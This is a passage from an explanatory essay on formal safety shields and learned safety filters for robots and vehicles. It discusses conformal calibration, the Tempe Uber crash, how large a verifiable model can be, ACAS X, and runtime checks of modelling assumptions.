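To correct the optimism, Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction on the recorded spills to choose a threshold for each model, aiming to let through at most about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. The camera-only filter then had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability above 0.02, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 0.24.

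| Bottle | Filter | Robot poured | Filter stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Camera only | 14% | 86% |
| Full | Camera and touch | 14% | 86% |
| Empty | Camera only | 18% | 82% |
| Empty | Camera and touch | 60% | 40% |

Both filters now missed spills at the same rate, close to the target. The missing sensor mainly made the robot less useful, because the camera-only filter also blocked most harmless movements. The 12% limit is proven, but as usual with conformal prediction, it holds only on average and only if future runs resemble the calibration runs.

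*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared safety filters built on three learned representations. After calibration, all three accepted hazards at about the chosen rate, as a theorem in the paper predicts. But the filter whose representation was learned only from safety labels refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. In the other representations, almost every safe movement shared a cell with a hazardous one, so the filters could not tell them apart. The encoder had created this ambiguity, rather than the robot's surroundings.

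### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had no formally verified shield, so the crash did not refute any proof. But the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash describes a modelling assumption that a proof could easily rely on too.

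The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's lane. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber added because of concern about false alarms.

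The operator was looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk.

In game or POMDP terms, the software's model lacked a transition that happens in reality, in which a person steps into the road where there is no crosswalk. A proof based on that model could have been valid, but it would not have applied to Herzberg's case. Adding the transition would have made the type of object less important. At about 43 miles per hour, firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops a car in 2.7 seconds, so a shield that kept "pedestrian" among the possibilities would have had time to act. It would also have braked for many harmless objects, the problem that led Uber to add the pause.

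### How large a model can be

Designers leave out possibilities partly because they overlook them and partly because tools cannot handle everything. These examples show the sizes that methods have reached:

| Task | Size of the model | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Shields for fully observed models | Billions of states | None |
| ACAS X table | 38 million points in its larger part | None in the table |
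| Support-based shield computed in parts | 1.2 million states | Rock quality |
| Shield for delayed observations | 1.1 million states | The last 1.5 seconds |
| Bounds on the best probability in a POMDP | About 200,000 states | State of a network |
| Shield on interval beliefs | 50 states; 82 were too many | Position of a robot |

The first figure comes from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which adds that real applications may need far larger models. Each extra yes-or-no feature can double the number of states, so a faster computer can handle only a few more features.

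Designers therefore simplify their model of the world before they verify it. The vertical table of ACAS X reduces all horizontal motion to one number, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so an intruder's turn appears only as a change in that number. This simplification makes the calculation possible, but it adds an assumption that somebody has to check by other means.

### Checking the assumptions in operation

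A sceptic could object that accidents tend to happen in situations the model leaves out, so proofs about the model give little assurance about the real machine. The Tempe accident fits this description, as does the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended in that collision, and they argue that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters. A proof that TCAS met its specification would not have prevented the collision. Cano Córdoba also points out that the delay shield's behaviour is undefined in situations the game does not cover.

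A proof replaces a general claim of safety with a list of assumptions that people can test one by one. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's analysis, for example, prompt reactions by pilots reduced the computed risk by a factor of 30,000, so data on how pilots respond is more useful than a slightly better table. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that every safety filter come with a statement of its constraints, its assumptions about sensors and motion, its deadlines and the computing resources it needs.

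Assumptions are also much quicker to test than outcomes. Airliners have a mid-air collision about once in 650 million flight hours. At the current 75 million hours a year, that is one roughly every nine years, so nobody can judge a new system by counting collisions. But TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast every advisory, and researchers and regulators combine these broadcasts with aircraft tracks, which can show whether pilots respond within the assumed five seconds. Monitoring TCAS has already helped ACAS X's developers remove many unwanted alerts.

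A robot can check some assumptions itself while it runs. If its shield assumes a maximum delay, it can use the time stamp on each message to check that the delay is within the limit. If a proof allows at most *k* missing measurements in every window of *m*, a simple counter is enough. Both checks can raise an alarm before the robot acts on bad data.

Missing transitions are harder to detect. An estimator can raise an alarm when its belief support becomes empty, meaning that no state in the model is consistent with the latest observation. But a support can be wrong without being empty. For the corridor robot whose designer assumed that moves never fail, the support can contain only cell 4 while the robot is really in cell 2, which looks the same. The support becomes empty only when another move east brings the robot to cell 3, which would be too late if that cell contained a pit instead of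 the goal.

A monitor also has the same blind spots as its sensors. No check on the colour images would reveal the temperature of the wax. Kim and colleagues propose testing sensors in the laboratory, where a better sensor is available for comparison. The test estimates how much of the uncertainty about the hazard each sensor removes. For the wax, the colour camera removed an estimated 22% and the infrared camera 80%. The colour camera's 87% accuracy was misleading because most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%.

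When a monitor raises an alarm, the machine needs a response that does not depend on the failed assumption. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed fallback such as braking or landing. Stopping to wait for help is usually possible for a car in a car park but not for an airliner ten seconds from another aircraft.
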